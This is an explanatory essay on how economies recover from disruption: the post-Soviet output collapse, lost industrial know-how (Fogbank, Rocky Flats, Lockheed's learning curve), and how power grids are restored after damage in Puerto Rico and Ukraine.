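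Konings and Walsh (1999), in *Disorganization in the process of transition*, studied 300 Ukrainian firms and found that disorganisation slowed employment and productivity growth in firms that had existed under central planning, especially those with the most outdated equipment. It made no difference to new private firms. This is good evidence for the theory, because a new firm can choose its suppliers instead of depending on partners the planner chose.

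There is another possible reason why complex goods fell furthest. Duchene argues that both Russia and Ukraine were bad at making complex goods of high quality, and that buyers could now get better ones from abroad. Poor quality and broken supply chains would both hit complicated products hardest, so a comparison between goods has trouble telling them apart. Surveys of firms can help, because a factory whose products nobody wants does not usually complain that it can't get materials. This is what Russian industrial firms gave as limits on their production:

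| Year | Shortage of materials | Too little demand | Shortage of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 82% | 4% | 18% |
| 1992 | 46% | 51% | 45% |
| 1993 | 23% | 41% | 62% |
| 1994 | 19% | 48% | 64% |
| 1995 | 22% | 47% | 64% |

The 1991 figure partly reflects price controls, which Russia mostly lifted in January 1992, but the later figures for materials are still high for a market economy. In Poland, the share of firms held back by shortages of supplies or workers fell from 62 percent in October 1989 to 10 percent the following April. In Kyrgyzstan in 1993, a year after price controls ended, 57 percent of food-processing firms still named materials as their main problem. Disorganisation therefore seems to have been a serious cause of the collapse in the former Soviet Union, especially in the first years, but a minor one in Poland.

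Ickes doubts that many firms behaved like the farm in the example. Most stayed with their old partners and hardly looked for new ones, which kept many chains together. Their problem was that customers would not pay prices that covered their new costs, so unsold goods piled up. The table fits this objection from 1993 onwards, when far more firms complained about demand and money than about materials.

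### Demand, credit, trade and the state

Some economists blame the collapse on a shortage of demand caused by tight budgets and tight money. In *Shock Therapy versus Gradualism*, Popov replies that there can't have been a general shortage of demand in countries where prices rose by several hundred percent a year. Russian prices rose by about 1,500 percent in 1992. But a particular factory may find no buyers even while people spend their money as fast as they can, especially once imports are available. Many Russian managers probably meant this when they complained about demand.

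The shortage of money is harder to separate from disorganisation, because each makes the other worse. A firm without cash or credit can't pay its suppliers on delivery. Suppliers that doubt they will be paid stop delivering, and then the firm has nothing to sell. By 1995 factories were probably idle more often for this reason than because a supplier had found a better buyer.

Linn argues that economists have paid too little attention to the break-up of the Soviet Union itself. Trade within the CIS fell by more than 80 percent between 1991 and 1993. The new states set up customs posts, and officials along the roads added their own charges. By one estimate, taking a Kyrgyz truck across Kazakhstan cost 1,500 dollars in bribes and informal fees. Albania was about as poor as some of the Soviet republics and was also leaving communism, but it had been isolated from its neighbours and had few links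 to lose. Its recession was much milder than those in Georgia and Kyrgyzstan.

The evidence on trade is mixed, however. In the Kyrgyz survey, industries that imported more of their materials did not report more shortages, which suggests that the broken links were inside the country. Popov adds that much of the trade could not have lasted anyway, since the other fourteen republics had been buying Russian fuel far below world prices. At world prices, ten of them would have run trade deficits of between 9 and 30 percent of GDP. Those republics lost a large subsidy as well as their trading partners, much like a damaged country that loses its outside help.

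Popov himself attributes the fall in output to the condition of the economies before the reforms and the collapse of the state during them. Across 28 countries leaving central planning, the level of development and earlier distortions in industry and trade explained more than 60 percent of the variation in how output changed. Adding inflation and the strength of the state raised this to over 85 percent. The speed of the reforms made no significant difference. Vietnam freed most of its prices almost overnight in 1989 and China did so gradually, but both had governments firmly in control and avoided a recession.

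One of his measures of state strength is how far tax revenue fell as a share of GDP. In Russia it fell from 41 percent in 1989 to about 24 percent in 1998. But firms that are failing, or bartering to avoid tax, also pay less, so the collapse may have caused part of the fall. China and Vietnam are more persuasive examples, although Blanchard and Kremer explain the Chinese case by its simpler, more scattered industry and by the state's continued orders to suppliers to deliver to state factories while private firms grew up around them. In their model too, a state that can still enforce deliveries or contracts prevents the collapse, so the two explanations largely agree here.

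### How much of the fall was real?

The economist Anders Åslund (2001), in *The Myth of Output Collapse after Communism*, argues that most of the fall was a statistical illusion. Managers under planning exaggerated their output to earn bonuses, while private firms afterwards hid theirs to avoid tax. Much of what Soviet factories made was also worth less than the materials in it. Fishermen caught excellent fish, for example, and factories turned it into tinned fish that was often inedible, but the statistics counted the processing as added value. Åslund therefore corrects the official figures step by step:

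| Output in 1995 | Russia | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Official, 1989 = 100 | 60.2 | 46.0 |
| Official, 1991 = 100 | 65.3 | 52.2 |
| After adding unregistered output | 85.5 | 76.0 |
| After removing worthless goods from the 1991 figure | 94.0 | 82.7 |
| After also removing hidden trade subsidies | 94.0 | 84.9 |

Each correction has some merit but goes too far. Starting from 1991 leaves out the fall in the last two Soviet years, when links between firms were already breaking. The estimate of unregistered output assumes that true output moved in line with electricity use, but Åslund himself notes that energy use per unit of output rose in the early years, so this method overstates how much output firms were hiding.

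The correction for worthless goods is the weakest. Åslund measures these goods by how much industry's share of GDP shrank, which assumes that the factories that closed had been producing waste. This method would count the Bishkek hay baler factory's output as waste, although the factory stopped because it couldn't get a compressor part.

More cautious estimates put the fall in output at about a third. *How Large Was the Output Collapse in Russia?* compares figures for production and consumption and concludes that Russian GDP fell by no more than a third, not by half. Blanchard and Kremer cite an estimate of 35 percent for the whole former Soviet Union between 1989 and 1994. Living standards fell less than output, since some of the lost production was weapons and goods nobody wanted. But losing about a third of output is enormous for a region where most factories were undamaged.

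### Seven years for Poland, thirty-three for Moldova

The figures below are official, so they probably make the falls look deeper and the recoveries slower than they were. For Poland, Uzbekistan, Estonia and Russia, they combine the yearly growth rates that Åslund reports, starting from 1989. Ukraine's figures start from 1990 and come from *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for Ukraine* in FRED, a database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Moldova's show output per person from 1990 and come from FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the Republic of Moldova*.

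| Country | Lowest output, as a share of the starting level | Output in 1999 | Back at the starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 82% (1991) | 122% | 1996 |
| Uzbekistan | 83% (1995) | 94% | after 1999 |
| Estonia | 62% (1994) | 76% | after 1999 |
| Russia | 55% (1998) | 57% | about 2007 |
| Moldova (per person) | 35% (1999) | 35% | 2023 |
| Ukraine | 41% (1999) | 41% | not by 2023 |

Poland's shortages ended within months and its firms found new customers in the West almost at once, which gave it an advantage over the Soviet republics. Its exports to countries outside the socialist bloc rose by 51 percent in 1990. Output fell much further in Estonia and the other Baltic states because they had been part of the Soviet economy, but they recovered earlier than Russia and Ukraine, which Linn attributes to their reforms and growing ties with Western Europe. Georgia had one of the worst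 falls, as civil war added to the disruption. According to FRED's *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for Georgia*, its output in 1994 was 28 percent of its 1990 level.

Ukraine's output fell for nine years and then grew by almost 7 percent a year until 2008. At that rate, the recovery-time formula gives a return to the 1990 level after about 22 years, in 2012. But output had reached only 75 percent of that level when the world financial crisis cut it by 15 percent in 2009. It fell by another 16 percent between 2013 and 2015, after Russia seized Crimea and war began in the east, and by 29 percent in 2022, when Russia invaded the rest of the country. In 2023 it was 47 percent of the 1990 level. Most of the losses after 2008 had little to do with disorganisation, but they came before Ukraine had recovered from the first collapse, and a slow recovery leaves more time for another disaster to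 interrupt it.

Some industries had still not recovered when national output began to grow again. Kyrgyzstan's flock fell from about 13 million sheep in 1990 to about 3 million in 2002, because the country had lost most of its markets for them in the rest of the former Soviet Union. By 1997, Blanchard and Kremer thought it was probably impossible to rebuild the old production networks in most of the region. Growth had to come from new firms and new trading partners.

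### When contracts or payments fail and the factories stand

Trade between firms revived quickly in Russia after 1921 and in West Germany after 1948, once firms had money they trusted. It took longer in the former Soviet Union in the 1990s, when suppliers were in new countries with new currencies, many firms expected their partners to go bankrupt, and much of what firms made could not compete with imports.

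If an economy lost its payment system or commercial records, for example through sabotage, but kept its government, currency and borders, it would probably look more like West Germany in 1948. Firms would still know most of their suppliers and expect them to be there next year, so they would have good reason to keep delivering. However, Western production is if anything more complex than Soviet production was, and it depends on contracts, credit and long relationships. If all of these failed for long, the model implies that modern supply chains would be very fragile because they are so long.

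To keep supply chains working, governments could order suppliers to keep delivering, as China did, or guarantee that they would be paid. In the example with the key workers, a guarantee can cost nothing. If the firm can credibly promise each worker the full wage whatever the others do, they all stay, and it earns enough to pay them. But the promise has to come from someone with money. Foreign companies could sometimes provide such guarantees in the 1990s, but after a global collapse there would be none able to do so. Blanchard and Kremer were wary of supporting old state firms for long, because subsidies weaken the incentive to change and the taxes that fund them hold back new firms. This objection matters less after sabotage, when most of the old firms are worth keeping.

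The longer the disruption lasts, the more equipment an economy loses. Firms in the former Soviet Union stripped machines for parts, and about three million Russians, many highly skilled, left the other republics for Russia. From 1992 to 1998 Russian investment averaged about a third of its 1989 level. If machines last 15 years, nearly half would have worn out in those seven years, and Russia would have replaced only about a third of those. That would have left it with roughly 30 percent fewer machines, a larger share than West German industry lost to bombing and ground fighting. The real loss was probably smaller, since idle machines wear out slowly and firms kept old ones running, but an economy that takes a decade to restore trade between its firms will also have to replace a lot of equipment.

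## When technical know-how is lost

When a factory stands idle for years, its workers may retire, move away or take other jobs, and the loss of their knowledge makes the factory harder to restart even if its machines survive. German and Japanese industry restarted quickly after 1945 partly because most of the people who had run it were still available.

### Skills that nobody wrote down

Most people who can ride a bicycle could not explain how they do it, and nobody learns to ride from a manual. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi use this example to explain tacit knowledge, which passes from person to person, usually through apprenticeship. Written instructions can survive in a library for centuries, but tacit knowledge can die out if one generation doesn't train the next. People can sometimes recover it. Some archaeologists believe they have relearned how Stone Age people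 made flint tools, but they had no instructions to copy and can't be sure their methods are the same.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied this idea to nuclear weapons, a technology most people assume can't be forgotten. They argued that if all the designers stopped work and trained no successors for about two generations, a later team would have to reinvent much of the craft, even with the old documents.

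They drew partly on the history of the first bomb programmes. In 1943 the physicist Eugene Wigner advised a colleague not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos, because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. In 1945 a spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design. Soviet scientists, with Stalin's full support, took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Mackenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that British scientists, several of whom had worked on the original, also took longer and produced a significantly different design.

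The time the two countries took to copy the bomb is weaker evidence than it seems. Both had to build an industry to produce the bomb's material, and the Soviet Union did so while devastated by war, so nobody can tell how much of the delay came from missing skills.

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories, who were emphatic that computer models did not replace human judgement. The staff had an interest in stressing their own importance, but they also described a case that reflected badly on them. The United States stopped nuclear testing for three years from 1958. Some senior staff left, and the others increasingly trusted their calculations. When testing resumed, one test showed that the calculations had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on the weapons. This suggests that people can lose a skill without noticing if nothing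 tests it.

The 1995 article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), also lists reasons not to exaggerate the argument. A later team would know that the task is possible, which would keep it from giving up after early failures. It could borrow skills from related industries, and it might settle for a cruder product. These reasons apply even more strongly to civilian industry. Engineers trying to restart a lost chemical process could usually hire people from similar plants, and customers might accept a lower grade for a while.

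### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. A plant at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee made it until 1989. The government then closed and dismantled the plant, leaving only a small pilot plant that had made test batches.

In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish one type and needed more Fogbank. By then it had few records of how Fogbank was made, and almost all the staff who understood the process had retired or left, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress. The agency recognised the danger and had a sensible plan to build a new factory early enough to allow two years of practice, use the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute material.

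The agency carried out all of this late or only in part. The new factory opened about a year behind schedule. Y-12 had not built a manufacturing facility in 30 years, so it was out of practice at that too, and the contractor underestimated the time needed to train staff and calibrate instruments. Work at the pilot plant ended in 2003 because the agency had moved the money to more urgent warheads. After funding returned in 2004, staff learned that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the product. The agency had also dropped the substitute early on, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. Its review of an earlier programme had warned against the belief that "we did it before so we can do it again".

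In March 2007 the agency found problems with the final batches of new Fogbank. It started a crash programme across its laboratories and factories, but finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late.

The new material didn't work properly because it was too pure, according to a 2009 Los Alamos article summarised by the defence news site TWZ in *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. The new team had reconstructed the process from historical records, but its modern plant removed an impurity that the old plant had left in. Nobody had recorded, tested or controlled the impurity in the 1980s, because nobody knew that a later production step depended on it. Once the new team understood this, they added the right amount on purpose.

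The original workers didn't know this either, so strictly speaking it was not tacit knowledge. The old plant got the right result by luck, and kept getting it as long as nobody changed anything. Fuller records would probably not have helped, and a retired worker could not have given the answer. A sample of the old material to compare with the new, or an old production line that was still running, would have been more useful.

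GAO puts the extra cost at 69 million dollars: 22 million to solve the production problems, 23 million for work on the substitute, which had resumed in 2007, and 24 million to keep the idle warhead assembly plant on standby and maintain its technicians' skills. A widely repeated total of 92 million dollars counts the substitute twice.

People still disagreed about whether the agency had forgotten anything. In a statement reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied losing the recipe but said it had to start from scratch because the plant had closed and it had lost experienced people. The Center itself blamed poor planning at least as much as the shortage of trained staff, and *Curating the Stockpile*, from the campaign group NukeWatch, argued that the agency had only needed to give the work some priority. GAO's dates partly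 support the critics, because the factory opened a year late and the warhead was delayed by almost exactly as long. But better planning would have exposed the impurity problem sooner without removing it.

The agency was making good Fogbank by the spring of 2008, about a year after it discovered the fault. That is fairly encouraging, because recovering the missing knowledge took about that long with money, a working plant and the laboratories' full attention. Construction, funding gaps and waiting took up most of the eight years since 2000.

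### A well-documented factory

Some restarts are slow even when good records survive. Between 1952 and 1989, the Rocky Flats Plant near Denver made most of the plutonium cores in today's American warheads, and its staff documented their work thoroughly. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes of their reports, laboratory notebooks, welding procedures and drawings, now held in a federal vault. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) says its staff still use the records to make better decisions.

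Even so, production has been slow to return. Los Alamos began making cores in 2007 but stopped again after about thirty. Congress later required the capacity to make 80 a year by 2030, with Los Alamos making 30 a year by 2026 and a new plant in South Carolina making the rest. In 2021 the NNSA told Congress that the South Carolina plant would not be ready until between 2032 and 2035. Los Alamos finished the first certified core of the new programme in October 2024, 35 years after Rocky Flats stopped. In August 2025 the Department of Energy ordered a special review of the whole effort.

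Much of the delay comes from building and equipping nuclear facilities to modern safety standards, not just from forgotten skills. But the records clearly weren't enough for the laboratory to pick up where Rocky Flats had left off.

### How fast experience fades

Both of these programmes were small and secret, and neither gives a rate of forgetting, but civilian aircraft production does. Between 1970 and 1984 Lockheed built 250 L-1011 TriStar wide-body airliners, at a rate that ranged from 4 to 42 a year. The company gave the economist C. Lanier Benkard its records of the labour that went into each plane.

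The labour needed per plane at first fell along an ordinary learning curve. The 112th plane took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about a sixth as many as the first. Orders then slumped and production slowed, and when production picked up again, each plane took far more labour than before. This increase would not be expected if workers only ever learned from experience.

Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, explains the reversal with two equations. Experience builds up with every plane and decays every month:

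experience this month = 0.96 × experience last month + planes built last month

Labour then depends on the stock of experience, where A is a constant:

labour hours per plane = A × experience^(−0.63)

Doubling experience cuts the labour per plane by about 35 percent. A factory keeps 96 percent of its experience from one month to the next, which leaves 61 percent after a year (0.96^12). Individual people are likely to forget much more slowly than that. Most of the loss probably came from turnover, and a union agreement made it worse. Senior workers could claim better jobs as they opened up and displace junior workers during layoffs, so one vacancy could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar work.

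The model fits the records closely in both good and bad years. Benkard checked other explanations, including a strike in 1977, the price of materials and the difficulty of building two models at once, and none accounted for the pattern as well.

The equations also give a rough estimate for a complete stop. After two years without production, the factory would have 0.96^24, or 37.5 percent, of its experience left. The next plane would need 0.375^(−0.63) ≈ 1.85 times as much labour as before the stop. Benkard's simpler model, which assumes that experience with one version of the plane is fully useful for another, has slightly faster forgetting and gives a figure of 2.15.

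| Length of the stop | Experience left | Labour per plane (before the stop = 1) | Labour per plane, simpler version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 61% | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 2 years | 38% | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 5 years | 9% | 4.7 | 6.8 |

These figures are extrapolations, since Lockheed never stopped production completely. The five-year row is the least reliable. In the simpler version, after five years a factory that had once reached its best performance would do worse than Lockheed did on its first plane, which is hard to believe. Total cost would rise by less than labour hours, because engines and materials don't become more expensive when workers forget. If labour were a third of the cost, an 85 percent increase in hours would raise the cost of a plane by about 28 percent.

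The model also implies that relearning is slow. Suppose a factory that had been running steadily closed for two years, then reopened with as many workers as before. At first it would build about 54 percent as many planes, because each one would take more labour. Since the workers learn only by building, low output slows their learning, and after two more years output would still be only about two thirds of its old level. In the recovery-time formula, lost experience reduces both the output left when work resumes and the growth that follows.

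Lockheed could have kept more of its know-how. Benkard suggests that a firm may profit from keeping workers through a slump even if they have little to do, or from arranging in advance to rehire the ones it lays off. He also mentions that Lockheed twice moved production of another aircraft, a naval patrol plane. The move between two production runs had little effect, but the one in the middle of a run was disastrous for the programme. A firm that has to finish its orders elsewhere because its factory is damaged may face the same difficulty.

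### Losing people or losing buildings

An attack can destroy both know-how and physical facilities, so it helps to know which loss lasts longer. Fabian Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares the two losses in physics, chemistry and mathematics departments at German and Austrian universities, using data from 1926 to 1980. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars, so some departments lost a large share of their staff while others lost nobody. During the war, Allied bombing destroyed some departments' buildings and spared others. Neither loss depended much on how well a department's research was going, so the comparison is close to an experiment.

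Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's research output by about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with about 0.05 for losing 10 percent of its buildings. The bombed departments later recovered, but those that had lost scientists remained behind in the long run. Losing the most eminent scientists did the most harm, which Waldinger attributes to their attracting other good ones.

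Bombed Japanese cities also recovered from the loss of their buildings. However, the difference between losing people and losing buildings is probably smaller in industry than in universities. Unlike a theoretical physicist, who can work in a borrowed room, a steelworker can't do much without a furnace, and one gifted person matters less in a steelworks than in a mathematics department. The dismissed scientists also left for good, many of them for other countries, whereas a factory that closes for a year can often rehire its workers.

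### Would a whole industry forget?

One could object that the weapons cases are unusual. One plant made Fogbank for one customer, in secret, and no other company made anything similar. The government then neglected it for a decade. None of this is true of making cement, bread or electric motors, where thousands of people in many firms and countries know the work, equipment makers train their customers, and anyone can buy a textbook.

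A skill is much more likely to survive a disaster if many people have it. If each person with the skill has a 50 percent chance of dying, the chance of losing all of them is about 3 percent when there are five and about one in a million when there are twenty. In practice the deaths would not be independent, since specialists tend to work at the same sites, but a skill that people practise in hundreds of places is very unlikely to be lost in a single disaster.

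Common skills also disappear slowly through retirement. If careers last 40 years and workers are evenly spread by age, only a quarter of them would retire during a ten-year shutdown with no training. Most of the rest would be rusty, and many would have found other work, but they could teach newcomers.

Ordinary industry does share some of the problems in the weapons cases. Any process may depend on something nobody has noticed, such as an impurity in a raw material, the local water or the habits of one supplier. Rebuilding a plant with new equipment and suppliers changes many of these at once. While similar plants are running elsewhere, engineers can compare them with the rebuilt one to find the difference, and can usually phone someone who has seen the problem before. If every plant in the world had stopped, restarting even a common process would become more like restarting Fogbank production.

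Industry could also lose skill gradually after a catastrophe. Lockheed's factory lost a great deal of experience during a slump, even though it never closed and was neither secret nor neglected. Benkard expects such losses to matter most in labour-intensive industries with high turnover, where workers learn by repeating tasks, such as aircraft, ships and service franchises. In chemicals and semiconductors, learning mostly means that engineers fine-tune the process. Much of that can survive as settings and written procedures, although the Fogbank case shows the risk of relying on them too much. The Ruhr mines of 1946 are a rough example of a mass industry that had lost skill. With many unskilled recruits, they could still produce coal, but much less per shift.

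In a large industry, lost know-how would usually mean several years of low productivity and poor quality. Losing the ability to make a product at all is a danger mainly for products that depend on a few people or a single plant.

### What keeps know-how alive

Continued production is the most dependable way to keep know-how, but production at a low rate may not preserve much efficiency. In Benkard's model, a factory that cut production to a tenth of its normal rate for two years would need about 68 percent more labour per plane when it returned to full production, compared with 85 percent more after a complete stop. At a quarter of the normal rate, it would need about 49 percent more. The model treats experience as one pool for the whole firm, so it may understate what a small team can retain if the same people do all the work.

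A small production line is much better at keeping the process working. It would have shown at once that the purer Fogbank failed, long before a warhead programme depended on it. It can also train new staff and give them a working example to copy. Judging by GAO's figures, this kind of insurance is not cheap. The nuclear weapons agency spent 24 million dollars in one year on keeping its warhead assembly plant on standby, slightly more than it spent on fixing Fogbank. For most products, a small line is worth paying for only where a long gap in production would do serious harm.

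Documentation costs much less and lasts for decades, but it has to include failures and odd details as well as the official procedure, because nobody knows in advance which will matter. Even excellent records leave out whatever their writers never noticed. Manuals for restarting civilisation and AI models trained on written text have the same gap. Samples of the finished material can fill part of this gap, since they contain the impurities whether or not anyone recorded them.

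Retired staff can supply what the documents leave out if somebody asks them in time. Eleven years passed between the last batch of Fogbank and the decision to make more, and by then almost all the experienced staff were gone. Even with experienced people, Britain had to solve many practical problems again when it built its own atomic bomb, because its scientists who had worked on the original had seen only parts of a project that employed thousands. Knowledge is normally divided this way in modern industry. A list of former employees is therefore most useful if it covers the whole process, including maintenance crews and suppliers' engineers.

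Sometimes avoiding a lost process is easier than recreating it. While refurbishing another American weapon, the agency failed to make a replacement for an ageing plastic part that it no longer manufactured. The military then relaxed an outdated requirement so that the agency could use the original material again, and enough was salvaged from retired bombs to finish the work. An industry rebuilding after a disaster could likewise strip parts from idle machines or relax specifications, although salvage would last only until the old machines ran out.

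## Restoring electricity

A country can keep its factories, suppliers and skilled workers and still produce very little without electricity. In mid-January 2026, during an unusually harsh winter, Ukraine needed about 18 gigawatts (GW) of power and could supply only about 11, according to *Energy System Resilience* (2026) by the International Energy Agency (IEA). A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Ukrainian engineers have been repairing their grid under Russian attack since 2022, so Ukraine offers more evidence than any other country on how a modern power system recovers from deliberate damage.

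### Why other industries wait for power

Electric motors drive most of the machines in a factory and the pumps that supply its water. A bakery without electricity can't run its mixers, even with a full store of flour, and its customers can't pay by card. Diesel generators can keep a hospital or a waterworks going, but few factories own generators large enough to run their production lines. Generators also need fuel from depots and filling stations, which use electric pumps.

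A power cut can also do lasting damage. In an aluminium smelter, the molten metal solidifies after several hours without power, and restarting the plant can take months. When Kyiv's heat supply failed in early 2026, building managers had to drain old heating systems, and pipes often burst during refilling, according to *Racing against the next winter* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW.

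Power stations depend on other industries in turn. Coal arrives by rail, gas pipelines need working compressors, and repair crews need phones to talk to the control room. After a long blackout, each of these may be unable to restart until the others do, much as German factories in 1946 waited for coal that the railways couldn't move. Grid operators therefore try to reconnect power stations, gas compressors, waterworks and telephone networks before ordinary factories and homes.

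If electricity stays short, someone has to decide who gets it. In January 2026 Ukraine's government told the state gas company and the railway to import up to half of the electricity they used. Ukraine needed 18 GW that month, but it would need more if its industry recovered, because the war had destroyed or closed many factories.

### Starting a grid from nothing

A grid has to match supply and demand from second to second. European grids run at a frequency of 50 hertz (cycles per second). If customers draw more power than the plants produce, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. When the frequency strays too far, automatic switches disconnect plants to protect their turbines, but each disconnection makes the shortage worse. A whole grid can go dark this way within seconds. On 31 January 2026, cascading failures spread across seven Ukrainian regions and into Moldova.

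Most large power stations can't restart by themselves. A coal plant, for example, needs electricity for its pumps, fans and coal mills before it can generate any. Operators therefore begin with the few plants that can restart alone, a procedure called a black start. Hydroelectric dams are well suited to this because they need very little power to open their gates. A diesel engine can start a gas turbine, and so can some large batteries.

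The operators first open the switches across the dead network so that they can reconnect it one section at a time. They then send power from the dam along a single line to a larger power station to run its pumps and fans. As that station starts up, they connect customers in small groups to give it a steady load. They build several of these separately powered areas, called "islands", at the same time in different regions. Before joining two islands, the operators must match their voltage and frequency and the timing of their cycles, because a bad match can wreck equipment on both sides.

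The early stages are slow because a small island is easy to upset. Just after a new group of customers connects, the frequency falls at a rate of

hertz per second = (extra load × 50) / (2 × H × capacity running)

The inertia constant, H, is the number of seconds for which the spinning machines could supply full power from their momentum, typically around 4. If an isolated grid with 200 megawatts (MW) of plant connects 10 MW of customers, the frequency drops by about 0.3 hertz per second, so the plant has only a few seconds to respond. On a grid with 20,000 MW running, the same 10 MW would barely change the frequency. After a long winter blackout, a street can draw far more power than usual when all its heaters and refrigerators switch on together, so operators have to connect fewer streets at a time.

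Nuclear plants are slow to restart because they need outside power for their cooling pumps and their staff must first complete lengthy safety procedures. This is a problem for Ukraine, where nuclear plants make up about half of the remaining generating capacity.

A grid is much easier to restart when a neighbouring grid still has power. When the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in April 2025, operators restarted them using hydroelectric plants and, in Spain, power from France and Morocco. Little equipment had broken, and most customers had electricity again by the next morning. A restart gets harder the longer it takes, because the batteries that operate the switches in substations usually last only several hours.

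### Repair times from hours to years

Once operators have restarted whatever still works, how long the remaining outages last depends on repairs. The US Defense Intelligence Agency estimates that Ukraine can repair most of its damaged substations within six months but needs at least a year for its large power plants. *Ukraine Needs at Least 1 Year to Repair High-Capacity Power Plants* (NAMPA, 2026), a Russian state news agency's story, quotes this estimate from the quarterly report of the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2026), who oversees American spending on the war. The table combines the estimate with figures from the IEA, OSW and the transformer market.

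| What has failed | Usual time to repair |
|---|---|
| Control software, with the equipment intact | Hours to days |
| Equipment hit by a typical attack drone | Several hours to about half a day |
| One high-voltage pylon | 8 to 48 hours |
| A whole overhead line | 5 to 6 weeks |
| An undersea power cable | 2 to 3 months |
| Most damaged substations in Ukraine | Up to 6 months |
| A large power station in Ukraine | At least a year |
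| A large power transformer, if there is no spare | About two and a half years on average |

Software faults are quick to fix because nobody has to manufacture anything. After hackers cut power to part of Ukraine in 2015, crews restored it within hours by driving to the substations and closing the switches by hand. Recovery takes longer if the staff can't trust any copy of the software, or if the fault has damaged the machines the software controls.

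Overhead lines use standard steel and cable that many firms make, and crews can put up temporary pylons. The number of crews matters most when the damage is widespread. Ten crews that each need two days per pylon can replace ten pylons in two days, but they need nearly three weeks to replace a hundred. The IEA warns that widespread damage to undersea cables would also take longer to repair, because there are few repair ships. When a cable between Estonia and Finland was damaged in 2024, no ship was available for months because the cable's owners had not arranged priority access.

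A power station takes longest to rebuild because it contains many large parts designed for that site, including boilers, turbines and generators, and workers have to install some before others. Substations are simpler, but each contains transformers, and the six-month estimate can hold only where there is a spare or donated transformer that fits.

### Transformers and data centres

Power stations generate electricity at a fairly low voltage, and a large power transformer steps it up for the main grid. Raising the voltage tenfold cuts the current needed to carry the same power to a tenth, and the losses in the wire to a hundredth. Other transformers step the voltage down again near the customers. If a station loses its step-up transformer, which can weigh a few hundred tonnes, it can't deliver its power even if everything else works.

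Manufacturers can't stock power transformers because they design each one for its project, as Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* explains. Skilled workers wind much of the copper by hand, and the insulation has to dry completely before it can withstand the voltage. In the consultancy's survey for the second quarter of 2025, reported by Power Magazine, American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a power transformer and 144 weeks for a step-up transformer. Prices had risen 77 percent since 2019, and demand for step-up transformers had grown 274 percent.

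Data centres are one of the main reasons. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* reports that waits for the biggest units have grown from 24–30 months to three to five years, as data-centre developers and utilities compete for the same factory slots. The average wait of 128 weeks, or about 29 months, is still within the old range, so on these figures the biggest units account for most of the increase. ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) reports waits of up to four years and forecasts that the shortage will last for years. Some developers now plan to generate power on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

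The boom may also help in the long run, because factories that open to supply data centres could make replacements after a disaster. Hitachi Energy is investing more than 1 billion dollars in American production, including a factory due to open in 2028, and Siemens is spending 421 million dollars on a factory in North Carolina.

Much of the wait for a new transformer is time in the queue before manufacturing starts. A government could move an emergency order to the front, or redirect a unit meant for a data centre if the voltages match, and a utility that had lost a transformer would then wait perhaps a year. This would work for a few transformers but not for hundreds. If factories can build 100 large units a year, replacing 300 would take three years even if those orders went first.

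### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria brought down transmission lines across Puerto Rico in September 2017 and left 1.6 million customers without power, in the longest blackout in American history. Most customers got power back within months, but full restoration took nearly a year. Since a crew can rebuild a high-voltage line in five or six weeks, the repair work itself can't explain the delay.

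Lack of money was a large part of the problem. The island's public electricity company had declared bankruptcy two months before the storm. It had neglected maintenance for years and lost many of its experienced line workers. Its largest power stations were on the south coast, while most customers lived in the north, so the power had to cross mountains where crews could reach some pylons only by helicopter. Nearly all materials came by ship, and Hurricanes Harvey and Irma had already drawn on the mainland's crews and spare parts.

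The company also made the delay worse. American utilities normally send each other crews after storms under mutual-aid agreements. Instead of asking for that help, the company gave a contract worth up to $300 million to Whitefish Energy, a tiny firm from Montana. It asked the mainland utilities for crews only after public anger ended the contract a few weeks later.

Households have since bought batteries and solar panels in large numbers. During Hurricane Fiona in 2022, many homes with both kept their power while the main grid failed. By 2025 the grid could also draw on more than 81,000 home batteries during shortages. Together these reliably supply only 20 to 30 MW, around 1 percent of the island's peak demand, though the IEA describes them as a backbone for the island's resilience.

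### Ukraine's power system since 2022

Crews in Puerto Rico had to repair the damage from only one storm, while crews in Ukraine have often had to repair the same plants repeatedly. The best measure of Ukraine's losses is dispatchable capacity, the output of plants that can run on demand, which excludes wind and solar. The first four rows of the table come from the IEA's *Ukraine’s energy security*, published in October 2025.

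| Date | Capacity available |
|---|---|
| Before February 2022 | 38 GW |
| After the first year of war | 19 GW |
| After the attacks of spring 2024 | 12 GW |
| Before winter 2024/25 | about 15 GW |
| Before winter 2025/26 (ministry forecast) | 17.6 GW |
| Mid-January 2026 | about 11 GW |

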